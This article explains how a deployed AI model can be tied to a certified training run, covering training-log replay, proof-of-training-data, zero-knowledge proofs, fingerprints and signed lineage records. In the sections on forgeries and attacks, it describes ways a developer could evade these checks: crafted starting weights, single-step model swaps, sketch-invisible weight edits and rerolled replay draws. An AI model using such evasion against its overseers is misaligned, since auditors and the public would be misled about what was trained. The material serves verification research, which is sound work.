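# Binding a Deployed AI Model to a Certified Training Run: Fingerprints, Provenance Tests and Lineage Records

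## What does a certificate about a training run leave unproved?

Binding a deployed AI model to a certified training run means showing that the model answering users is the one whose training somebody checked, or is derived from it. The certificate covers how one set of weights was produced. Developers and their customers routinely change those weights afterwards, and a person using the model through a website sees only a product name.

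A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. A language model produces text piece by piece, by running the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has 400 billion weights, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. A training run is the whole sequence from the random start to the last step. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. For example, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud trained a small model of 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023).

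Their paper also defines the Proof-of-Training-Data problem, in which a developer wants to convince a verifier that the final weights $W^*$ are the result of training on a dataset $D^*$. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings needed to repeat the run, and the series of checkpoints ending in $W^*$. A developer who used forbidden data would have a motive to report something else. A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject one that names other data with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where both deltas are far below one half. With such a protocol, a verifier could vouch for the amount of data and computation that went into a model, for the absence of certain data, such as texts on writing cyber exploits, or for the presence of training data meant to make the model safer.

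Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests and do not claim a provable protocol. They concede that the tests miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights, either of which could be enough to insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). Even with perfect tests, the claim would concern only $W^*$. It would not cover a faithful repeat of the same run, because hardware noise means that no two runs end in exactly the same weights.

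### What happens to weights after the run

Most of what people do to a finished model is ordinary engineering, with no intent to deceive.

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, so that the model follows instructions, takes on a tone or learns a speciality. It changes the weights themselves. A cheaper variety leaves them alone and trains a small add-on set of weights, an adapter, which the deployer loads alongside the original or folds into it.
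- Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Llama 4 Scout, Maverick's smaller sibling, has 109 billion weights, which take up about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 55 at 4 bits. Meta says that the 4-bit form fits on a single Nvidia H100 processor.
- Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero, or cuts out whole parts of the network.
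- Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Meta distilled Maverick in this way from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was itself still in training. A student can pick up a good deal of its teacher's behaviour without sharing any of its weights.
- Outright replacement puts a different model behind the same name.

The line between "the run" and "later changes" is less clear than this list suggests. After the main stage of training, Meta put Maverick through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts), then light training on preferences between answers. The protocol of Choi and colleagues does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. A certificate under this protocol could therefore cover Maverick's training only through supervised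 fine-tuning, and the rest of Meta's own recipe would count as an uncertified change. Readers of a certificate need to know the last checkpoint it covers.

### Three links between the run and the user

A full binding needs evidence for three links. The training link ties the run to its final weights, and the transcript tests belong here. The modification link ties those weights to a modified version of them. The serving link ties that version to the system that answers users. These links can fail separately. For example, a flawless training link does not help a user whose provider has loaded a different file.

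The serving link covers more than the model file. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note that a product such as ChatGPT consists of several models and components, including input and output filters, and that these change throughout the product's life. They list as an open question how to verify that the deployed model version is the one an auditor examined. A public registry of versions might help, but they find it unclear what it should contain or how to verify its entries.

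They also sketch a stricter scheme in which the developer loads the whole system into secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that can sign a statement about what runs inside them. When the audit ends, the enclaves issue a certificate of the system under test, and each later answer to a user can come with a certificate to compare against it. Any change to the system breaks the match, so the scheme would detect a swapped model but would also flag a harmless bug fix. Reuel and colleagues note that systems may change more often than auditors can audit them.

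### The same model, or a descendant of it

The alarm causes trouble because it relies on only one test. An identity test checks whether the weights in use are the certified weights, within a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, anyone who has the file can easily run the test by computing the file's hash, a short code that changes if a single bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash of the certified checkpoint. A descent test, which some authors call a provenance test, checks whether someone made the model in use by modifying the certified one.

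An exact copy of the certified model passes both the identity test and the descent test. Failing the identity test reveals little, because a compressed copy of the certified model fails it just as a rival company's model does. Passing the descent test shows which model the deployed one started from, but not what was done to it afterwards. Somebody may have fine-tuned it on exactly the data certified as absent from the training run.

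Suppose a developer trains a model, and a verifier certifies that the developer used only the declared dataset to produce the final weights. Five companies then each offer a service under the certified model's name.

| Deployment | What the deployer did | Same weights as the certified checkpoint? | Descended from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Loaded the file unchanged | Yes | Yes, trivially |
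| 4-bit copy | Quantized the weights from 16 bits to 4 | Not by hash; possibly, under a looser tolerance | Yes |
| Light fine-tune | Trained briefly on its own customer-service dialogues | No | Yes |
| Merge | Averaged the weights with those of an uncertified model | No | In part |
| Unrelated model | Loaded another model altogether | No | No |

All five look the same to the user. The choice of tolerance matters most for the 4-bit copy, because a verifier who requires matching hashes rejects a deployment that most engineers would call the same model. The merge poses a different problem, because a claim that it descends from the certified run would be true even though half of what went into the average comes from a run that nobody checked.

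### Who would cheat, and in which direction

A large research literature deals with telling whether one model comes from another, but it developed around a different dispute. A company releases a model under a licence, or has one stolen, and later suspects that a competitor's product is a copy whose origin the competitor is hiding. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) reflects this framing in its title. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) shares it, and treats the question of whether a deployed model derives from a protected source as unsolved.

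The usual tool is a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model. It may be intrinsic, meaning that training produces it without the developer's intervention, or the developer may plant it. Some authors call only the intrinsic kind a fingerprint and the planted kind a watermark. In an ownership dispute, a good fingerprint survives fine-tuning, pruning and anything else a thief might do to remove it.

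A certificate gives a dishonest deployer a reason to claim descent from the certified run rather than hide it. The fifth deployer in the example runs a cheaper model, or a more capable one trained on forbidden data, and points to the certificate. It would like its model to carry the certified model's fingerprint and has no reason to remove one, so the property that matters is how hard the fingerprint is to forge.

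A fingerprint test that works well for proving ownership can mislead a verifier of certificates, because it may also flag models distilled from the fingerprinted one. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a test in which the owner writes a private set of templates for arranging answers, trains the model to follow them on one subject, and later looks for them in a suspect model's replies to ordinary questions. The test identified the fingerprinted model in all 57 combinations of model and condition tried, and it flagged none of the unmarked models checked. It also flagged a distilled model when only 5% of the distillation data came from the marked subject. This is useful to an owner looking for unlicensed distillation, but a distilled model has its own weights and training data, so it would pass as related to a certified model whose training run it never went through. The results on unmarked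 models show that ordinary models do not pass by accident, but not whether a deployer could train one to pass on purpose.

Some of this literature addresses forgery, but by people who falsely claim to own a model. *SELF* (2025) warns that someone could craft special inputs to claim a model that others trained independently. *iSeal* (2025) warns that anyone who holds the weights could use intrinsic fingerprints to claim ownership, and proposes that the original trainer plant a secret during training, without which nobody can make a valid claim. Its argument assumes that the trainer is honest and that the thief can read the base model but not alter it. With certificates, the trainer may be the one cheating. A developer who certifies a clean model and then serves a dirty one holds the secret, controls both sets of weights, and can plant the same mark in each.

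Choi and colleagues draw a similar distinction at the training link. In proof-of-learning, an older idea, a developer supports a claim to own a model by showing the record of its training. Proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computation than the original run took. Proof-of-Training-Data has to defeat any forger whose attack is computationally feasible, because the suspect is now the developer, who has already carried out the run and has plenty of time.

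Deployers would still have reason to hide that their model was derived from another if a regulator withdrew the original model's certificate or ordered that model off the market.

### Two cases from practice

When Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta noted in the same sentence that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Testers then noticed that this was not the model Meta had released for download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* recounts. LMArena complained in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

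The experimental version had ranked second. On 12 April the released one stood 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place gap probably overstates the difference between them, since neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally. Part of the gap also came from presentation, because the experimental version fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting. Still, two sets of weights had shared one name, and the higher ranking belonged to the set that the public could not get. Meta's announcement did not explain how the two were related, so a reader could not tell whether one was a fine-tune of the other or both came from a common ancestor.

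The same launch also had a smaller problem at the serving link. Users complained that Maverick's quality varied between hosts, which Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed to hosting software that still needed a few days of adjustment. If he was right, the hosts were running identical weights but providing different services.

Maverick was not an isolated case. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 providers on the leaderboard and counted 27 private Meta variants before the release of Llama 4. They found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matches the one a provider sells. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

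The other case involves a government tester, and there is no suggestion of bad faith. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 complete solutions in 10 attempts. Anthropic had given AISI a newer checkpoint in the meantime, and both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview.

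Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show whether the newer one is better at this test. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally able checkpoints would show a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. If AISI had given the earlier checkpoint ten attempts there too, and all had failed, the p-value would be about 0.21, which is still weak evidence of a difference.

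Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives better evidence that the two differ. It pools about fifteen cyber benchmarks and separates an early internal checkpoint, which scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. Some of the public argument over whether Mythos was overrated came from people quoting results for the early checkpoint. Epoch AI identifies AISI's newer checkpoint as the partners' version, so AISI's April figures, the first public results from a government tester, are for weights that the partners were not using.

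## How can final weights be tied to the training run that produced them?

Two checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, and an outsider could not tell from the name where in a training run either came from. A large run takes weeks and happens in private, so only the developer can keep the record that supplies this information. Since the developer may falsify that record, a scheme for linking weights to a run has to make a false record either expensive to produce or likely to fail a check, and the check has to use far less compute than the training did.

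### Logging, committing and replaying

Each training step computes new weights and a new optimizer state from the current weights $\theta_i$, the current optimizer state $s_i$ (running statistics that help decide how far to move each weight) and a batch of data $d_i$. If $f$ stands for the training code, then $(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$. Anyone who has the code and these three inputs can repeat that step without repeating the others, and most schemes build on this.

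1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the starting weights and the code, which is a hash that fixes them without revealing them.
2. At every step, the developer logs hashes of the inputs and the outputs.
3. Each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Whoever later alters, drops or reorders an entry has to rebuild the rest of the chain.
4. Once an entry is in the chain, a random draw decides whether somebody replays that step and compares the results.
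5. At the end, the verifier hashes the released weights and looks for a match with the last state in the log.

The verifier has to draw the steps to replay after the entry is recorded, because a developer who knew them in advance could train honestly on those steps and cheat on the others.

Suppose that the verifier replays each step with probability $p$, and that a replay always exposes a false step. The probability that $k$ false steps all go undetected is then $(1-p)^k$. At $p$ = 1%, the verifier catches a run with 100 false steps about 63% of the time, since $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and a run with 500 false steps about 99% of the time. For a fixed $p$, the length of the run doesn't affect these probabilities, but checking a million steps takes a hundred times as much work as checking ten thousand.

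The formula depends only on the number of false steps, not on what each one does. A developer who loads another model's weights in the middle of a run commits only one false step and, at $p$ = 1%, has a 99% chance of escaping detection, whereas one who spreads undeclared data over thousands of steps will almost certainly be caught. Replay therefore needs to be combined with a test for sudden jumps.

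### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme designed for ownership disputes and for checking the work of outside computers that train part of a model for somebody else. The trainer starts from random weights, trains as usual, and logs the intermediate weights and the order in which the data was used. A verifier picks some pairs of logged states, retrains from the first state in each pair to the second, and compares the result with the logged one. The scheme does not change the architecture or the training algorithm.

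Jia and colleagues' security argument concerns a thief who has the final weights but not the log. Working backwards from the last state means inverting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and they found that this takes at least as much work as training forwards.

Because of hardware noise, even an honest replay does not match the log exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the verifier retrains a segment from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, obtains $\hat W_i$ where the developer reported $W_i$, and accepts if, with high probability,

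$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon.$$

The left side is the error as a share of the distance the weights moved during the segment. Setting $\epsilon$ too loose lets forgeries through, and setting it too tight rejects honest trainers. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that requires matching hashes, which an honest trainer can fail because of hardware noise alone.

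Attackers broke the scheme without inverting the training process. Deng and colleagues credit the forgeries to two 2022 papers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Thudi and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues explain the methods. An attacker can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the stolen ones, because statistical tests of randomness are too loose to detect this. The forged training run can then be short. Alternatively, the attacker can slightly perturb real examples, or choose their order, so that the next step moves the current weights towards the stolen ones. Each step is a genuine training step on the data in the log, so a replay confirms it. Also in 2022, the seven researchers who proposed the scheme wrote a paper with Congyu Fang on the limits of formally proving or disproving its robustness.

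These forgeries show that a replayable log alone is not enough for a certificate, because it proves only that some path of valid steps leads to the released weights, not that the developer took that path.

*PoLO* replaces the replay with a chain of watermarks. It divides training into stages and plants a watermark in the weights at each stage, derived from a hash of the previous stage's weights and settings. The verifier extracts the watermarks instead of retraining, which takes 1.5 to 10% of the resources needed for verification under the older schemes. In tests on image classifiers and the language model BERT, forging the chain took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing it honestly. Deng and colleagues consider an attack a failure if it takes at least as many resources as honest training. That standard suits a marketplace, where a thief wants a cheap profit, but it is too weak for a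 certificate, where the forger may be the developer. The verifier also never sees the data, so the chain is evidence of effort but cannot show that the developer left out any particular text.

### Proof-of-training-data

The Proof-of-Training-Data protocol closes the forgers' routes by taking two choices away from the trainer: where the weights start and in what order the data arrive. Both follow from a seed, which the trainer has to compute from the dataset itself:

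$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ \dots \circ H(d_a)\circ s_{rand}\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data points, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $s_{rand}$ is a 32-bit number that trainers may pick so that they can run several experiments. Changing one bit of one document changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A forger can no longer craft documents to suit the current weights, because the documents must be final before anyone knows those weights.

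The verifier must still confirm that the checkpoints fit the prescribed order. To do this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly fits text it has just trained on better than comparable text. They measure this as $\mathcal M(d,W) = \mathbb E_{d'}[\mathcal L(d',W)] - \mathcal L(d,W)$, the average loss (prediction error) on held-out text minus the loss on document $d$. In an honest run, this difference for a segment's documents jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fades. Checking 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, if running a model takes a third as much computation as training it.

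They then attacked their own model, with mixed results.

- **Gluing** joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, which is the one-step swap from above. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints spikes at the joint, and the later checkpoints show no trace of the data from before it.
- **Interpolation** disguises the joint with invented checkpoints that lie on a straight line between the two runs. Nobody trained these, so the memorization pattern is missing.
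- **Subtraction** means declaring data that the trainer skipped. A test on 1% of the data separated honest segments from those with as little as 5% missing.
- **Addition** means training on extra data in secret. The memorization test cannot find this, because the verifier does not know which documents to try. When the trainer added data to one segment (5% of computer code, or 50% of ordinary text), the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the fraud.

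The protocol tests the history of the weights, but it still misses small additions confined to a few segments. Retraining is also a coarse check, since the test run had only 18 segments and repeating one means redoing more than 5% of the run. The verifier also needs the data, the code, the weights and suitable hardware, all of which a company would be reluctant to share.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, log every step instead of every thousandth and replay a random 1% of them on the developer's own machines during training. The verifier later reads the log, which takes little computing power. They designed the method to make published research results trustworthy, but a certificate needs the same guarantee they seek, that the weights came from a specific stream of data with no undeclared updates.

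Committing to all the weights at every step would be too slow, so Liu and Sharma commit to a small summary called a sketch. They multiply each weight matrix $\theta^{(j)}$, whose rows have $d_j$ entries, by a fixed random matrix $Q_j$ with $l_j$ columns, where $l_j$ is a small fraction of $d_j$. The columns of $Q_j$ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A hash of the products then goes into the log.

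To cheat without changing the sketch, a forger must change some row by a $\delta$ such that $\delta Q = 0$. If $\delta$ altered $l$ or fewer numbers, then $l$ or fewer rows of $Q$ would cancel out when combined, which almost surely never happens for a random $Q$. A change that leaves the sketch the same must therefore alter at least $l+1$ numbers in every row it touches. For example, if rows have 2,048 entries and the sketch keeps about 1% of that width, $l$ is 21, and a forger must alter at least 22 numbers in each changed row. This rules out edits to only a few weights per row, which a spot check of individual weights would miss.

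Each log entry records the sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch before a training step, then the new sketch and state hash after it. A second set of hashes covers every short window of text in the batch, so that someone who has a document can later check whether the run used it. The developer also commits to the compiled training code, and the system measures its size because the developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a single-use key.

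The hash of the new entry determines whether the step is replayed. If so, the system restores the earlier state, reruns the committed code, and compares the sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Replaying immediately on the same machine largely avoids the problem of hardware noise.

**The two soundness bounds.** A soundness bound limits how often a verifier accepts a false claim. Liu and Sharma prove one for false steps and one for released weights that do not belong to the log. For $k$ or more false steps, the probability of acceptance is at most $\bar\epsilon^{\,k}$, with

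$$\bar\epsilon = \max\!\left(1 - p\,\frac{g_{\min}}{|\Theta|},\; 1-p\right),$$

leaving out a negligible term for breaking the cryptography. Here $p$ is the replay probability, $|\Theta|$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g_{\min}$ is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change can touch.

The term $1-p$ is 0.99, but the other term is larger and therefore sets the bound. With 2 billion weights and $g_{\min}$ = 22, as in the example, the larger term is about 0.9999999999, so even 500 false steps would leave the guaranteed chance of detection below one in ten million. This worst case describes a forger who edits the weights directly without changing the sketch or the optimizer state, so that only the single randomly chosen weight can expose the edit. Because of this case, the theorem alone does not guarantee the simple replay arithmetic against every forger. Training on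 undeclared data ordinarily changes the sketch or the optimizer state, and the figure of 0.99 per step then applies.

The bound on released weights is much stronger. When the developer saves a checkpoint, a hash of the complete weights goes into the log. If every logged step was valid, the verifier will accept a file that is not one of the logged checkpoints only if somebody has found two inputs with the same hash, which is practically impossible. The developer may log several checkpoints, and the verifier can see which one the file matches, so it can trace two versions of a model from one run to their separate checkpoints. The match must be exact, so a copy quantized to 4 bits would fail.

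Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a 100-million-weight model, they substituted, added and removed training sequences. Replaying 1% of the training steps caught nearly every attack that would be large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research, and the detection rates matched the theory almost exactly. On two Nvidia H100 processors, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Those measurements cover 100 million tokens (word pieces) of training, a tiny part of a real run. Llama 4 Maverick has about 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

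The attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easy for random replay to catch. A swap of the whole model in a single step would still go undetected 99 times in 100. Choi and colleagues' method would detect the jump in distance between checkpoints, but the log in *Training Witnesses* contains only hashes of the sketches, which can't be used to compute distances. The system can optionally log the model's top predictions on each batch, and an abrupt change in those might reveal the swap.

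The matrix $Q$ is public, and each row can change in $d-l$ independent directions without altering the sketch. A forger could therefore train honestly and then search those directions for a harmful change. Liu and Sharma tried this on the 100-million-weight model. They optimized for changed behaviour on one set of short sequences and unchanged behaviour on another, while keeping the sketch error small and restricting updates to directions that don't alter the sketch. Reducing the sketch error made it much harder to change the target behaviour without damaging the rest, and the sketch at ordinary numerical precision exposed every attempt they plotted. This is encouraging, but they tried only one attack on one small model, and a better search might succeed.

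The developer controls the computer that runs this process, so a developer who could see that the draw had selected a false step might alter the step slightly and draw again until the selection fell elsewhere. To prevent this, a small program called the attestor computes the hashes with secret keys and discards each key after use. The verifier also counts an abandoned run as a failure. Without that rule, if each step had a 1% chance of selection, a developer with 100 false steps would need fewer than three full runs on average to get a clean log, since $1/0.99^{100} \approx 2.7$.

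The formal version of the scheme assumes a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly. The fast version, which Liu and Sharma built, instead runs the attestor inside an obfuscated virtual machine. They assume that the developer cannot forge the attestor's behaviour, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. They describe their defence of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort", and they did not commission a professional security audit. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a false log, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. But a frontier developer could put a team of specialists on the same problem for months. Anyone who extracts the keys can fabricate any training history, so the fast version gains its speed by trusting a program held by the developer under scrutiny.

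The guarantee also doesn't cover the starting weights. The system accepts any starting weights so that it also works for fine-tuning, and it relies on the verifier to inspect them. For a run from scratch, a verifier could borrow the seed rule of Choi and colleagues and require starting weights determined by the data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted attestor. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. To prove a training step, the developer commits to the weights and the data, rewrites the step as equations between whole numbers in a finite range, and proves that the committed values satisfy all of them. Matrix multiplications are very large sums, and an interactive method called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds of questions and answers.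 For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute this to several causes. The proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI processors handle 8 or 16, and they must account for every intermediate value of the computation. Proving a single light fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

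Published systems that prove ordinary training handle far smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the overheads of several: zkPoT, which Garg and colleagues used in 2023 to prove the training of a simple statistical model; ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues; and Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, which proves complete steps of training an image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* handles much larger models because it proves something other than ordinary training.

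| System | Model | Weights | Time to make the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour of commitments | History: a declared algorithm ran on committed data |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | History, step by step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | History, step by step |
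| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, once | Final weights: their score on chosen texts |

The test run in Choi and colleagues' experiments was 18,000 steps long. At Kaizen's rate, proving a run of that length would take about six months for a network with a twelfth as many weights.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced a faster approach. It has a specialised proof for ReLU, a simple function common in neural networks, and combines the proofs for different layers and steps so that the prover doesn't have to work through them in order. Liu and Sharma report that it takes under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues warn that published performance figures are based on different security levels, number formats and input sizes, so comparing this figure with Kaizen's doesn't give a reliable ranking. Like Kaizen, *zkDL* proves how a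 model was trained, but for models thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

*zkLLMPoT* tests the final weights without examining the training history. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses a set of test texts, so nobody can tune the weights to the test. The developer then proves what loss the committed weights reach on those texts, and the auditor accepts if the loss is within a range agreed beforehand. The time required does not depend on the number of training steps, and it reaches 131 seconds at 13 billion weights. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, not timings of a complete proof.

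The statement is too weak to bind weights to a training run. Any model whose loss falls in the agreed range passes, even if it was trained on forbidden data or comes from another company. Liang and colleagues caution against reading such a certificate as a guarantee of provenance. The commitment is still useful because it fixes one set of weights that later proofs can refer to, including proofs of single answers that some services might attach to their output. However, it fixes a rounded copy, because the proof uses whole-number versions of the weights.

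*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the step-by-step history. Other protocols prove the entire training process, while this one proves how close the final weights are to the best possible ones. Unlike a test score, this can tie the weights to a committed dataset. The approach suits simple models with one best solution that a prover can locate, which large neural networks generally lack. Even where it works, it would not show how the weights were produced, so a different training run that reached the same optimum would also pass.

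Proofs of history also have a confidentiality problem. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they keep data and weights private but reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, to the verifier, who checks it as part of the proof.

### A blueprint for the largest runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept that existing systems cannot scale to the largest runs and propose a different design. They also object to proofs that use whole-number arithmetic. Processors train with rounded decimal numbers, so these proofs verify a different computation from the one that took place. They argue that this is tolerable for a single answer, but not when proving that a particular sequence of operations happened.

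One design combines sampling with proofs. Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights, and a "genesis proof" ties these to the physical cluster. During training, the processors commit to six intermediate results per layer at every step. An auditor can then pick a step for the developer to rerun from stored weights. A special-purpose program proves that the results match both the earlier commitments and the declared procedure, using the same number formats as the hardware. The proof avoids most of the computation needed to prove a whole run because it covers only sampled steps and checks results instead of recomputing everything.

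The developer could still commit to a consistent but fictitious run while doing the real computation elsewhere. The design therefore adds an independent witness, preferably a device that the auditor installs on the network cables between the machines. The device records hashes of the traffic, and a replay of the declared run must reproduce them. It serves the same purpose as the obfuscated program in *Training Witnesses*, but the developer does not own the device. It cannot record traffic inside a single machine.

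For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a training overhead of 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the overhead comes from making the processors give identical results on every repetition. The developer would also keep the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which take up about 81 terabytes. They cite an earlier estimate that conventional zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training.

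Nobody has built the system, and its overhead is projected from measurements of some components on much smaller setups. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text and include some of today's frontier models. It is designed for pre-training, the main stage of training on general text, so a certificate would not cover supervised fine-tuning. The protocol of Choi and colleagues can still cover that stage.

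## What can signed records show about later changes to a model?

Suppose a verifier has tied the certified checkpoint to its run. One of the five companies from the earlier example then fine-tunes that checkpoint briefly on its own customer-service dialogues. To save money, it compresses the result to 4-bit weights and deploys the compressed copy. The hash of the deployed file matches neither the certified checkpoint's hash nor the fine-tuned version's. The company can still link the three files if someone signs a record of the input and output files' hashes at each change.

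### Hashing and signing

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The best known general attack needs about $2^{128}$ attempts to find two files with the same hash, so matching hashes mean identical files for all practical purposes. Large models consist of many files or layers. A signer can hash these separately and combine the results in a Merkle tree, which means joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left:

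$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}}\circ h_{\text{right}}).$$

Changing any weight changes the root of the hash tree, and the layer hashes can help locate the change. If a company retrains only the last few layers, the hashes of the other layers still match the certified ones, so a verifier who has both lists can see which layers changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so the comparison then shows only that the files differ. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 218 gigabytes of Llama 4 Scout takes less than four minutes.

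If a company loads an adapter alongside the original weights, the certified file does not change, so its hash still matches even though the service behaves differently. The signed list therefore has to cover every file the server loads.

The developer signs the root with a private key (a secret number), and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The reader still has to find out whose key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service used by open-source software projects, addresses this by having signers log in with an existing account, such as a company email address. It then issues a certificate, valid for only minutes, that links the account to a new key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a project that uses Sigstore to sign model files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the project as a crucial building block that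 would need additions to track a model's full lineage.

### How a public log exposes false signatures

Somebody who takes over the developer's account can still sign a bad file in the developer's name. To make this visible, Sigstore records signatures in a public log called Rekor. The log is a Merkle tree, and new entries can only be added at the end. Its operator regularly publishes the current root.

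Anyone can check that an entry is in the log by requesting the hashes beside the path from that entry to the root and recomputing the root from them. This takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes for a log with $n$ entries, so in a log of a billion entries the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, so the operator cannot quietly delete an entry.

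If users reject any signature that is missing from the log, a forger has to publish the forgery there. The real developer can then find it by searching the log for its own name, and warn people. The developer can detect the forgery only after it has been published, and only by checking the log. A dishonest log operator could also show the victim and the developer different logs, so careful readers of the log compare the roots they have received with each other.

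### One record for each change

Let $x_i$ be the hashes of the inputs to change $i$, $y_i$ the hash of its output, and $m_i$ a description of what the company did. The company signs

$$R_i = \big(x_i,\; y_i,\; m_i,\; H(R_{i-1})\big),$$

where the last item is the hash of the previous record. For the company in the example, with invented and shortened hashes, the records look like this:

| Record | Signer | Inputs | Output | Other contents |
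|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Developer and verifier | Training data `d1…` | Certified checkpoint `a7…` | Which checks the run passed |
| Fine-tune | Company | Checkpoint `a7…`, dialogues `d2…` | New weights `b3…` | Code, settings, hash of the certificate |
| 4-bit copy | Company | New weights `b3…` | Compressed weights `c9…` | Tool and version, error per layer, hash of the fine-tune record |
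| Deployment | Company | Compressed weights `c9…` | The running service | Public key of the service, hash of the 4-bit record |

A verifier starts from the service and works backwards.

1. Hash the deployed file and compare the result with `c9…`.
2. Check the signature on each record and look for the record in the public log.
3. Check that each record's input is the previous record's output.
4. Recompute the hash of each earlier record and compare it with the reference in the next one.
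5. Stop on reaching `a7…`, the hash in the certificate.

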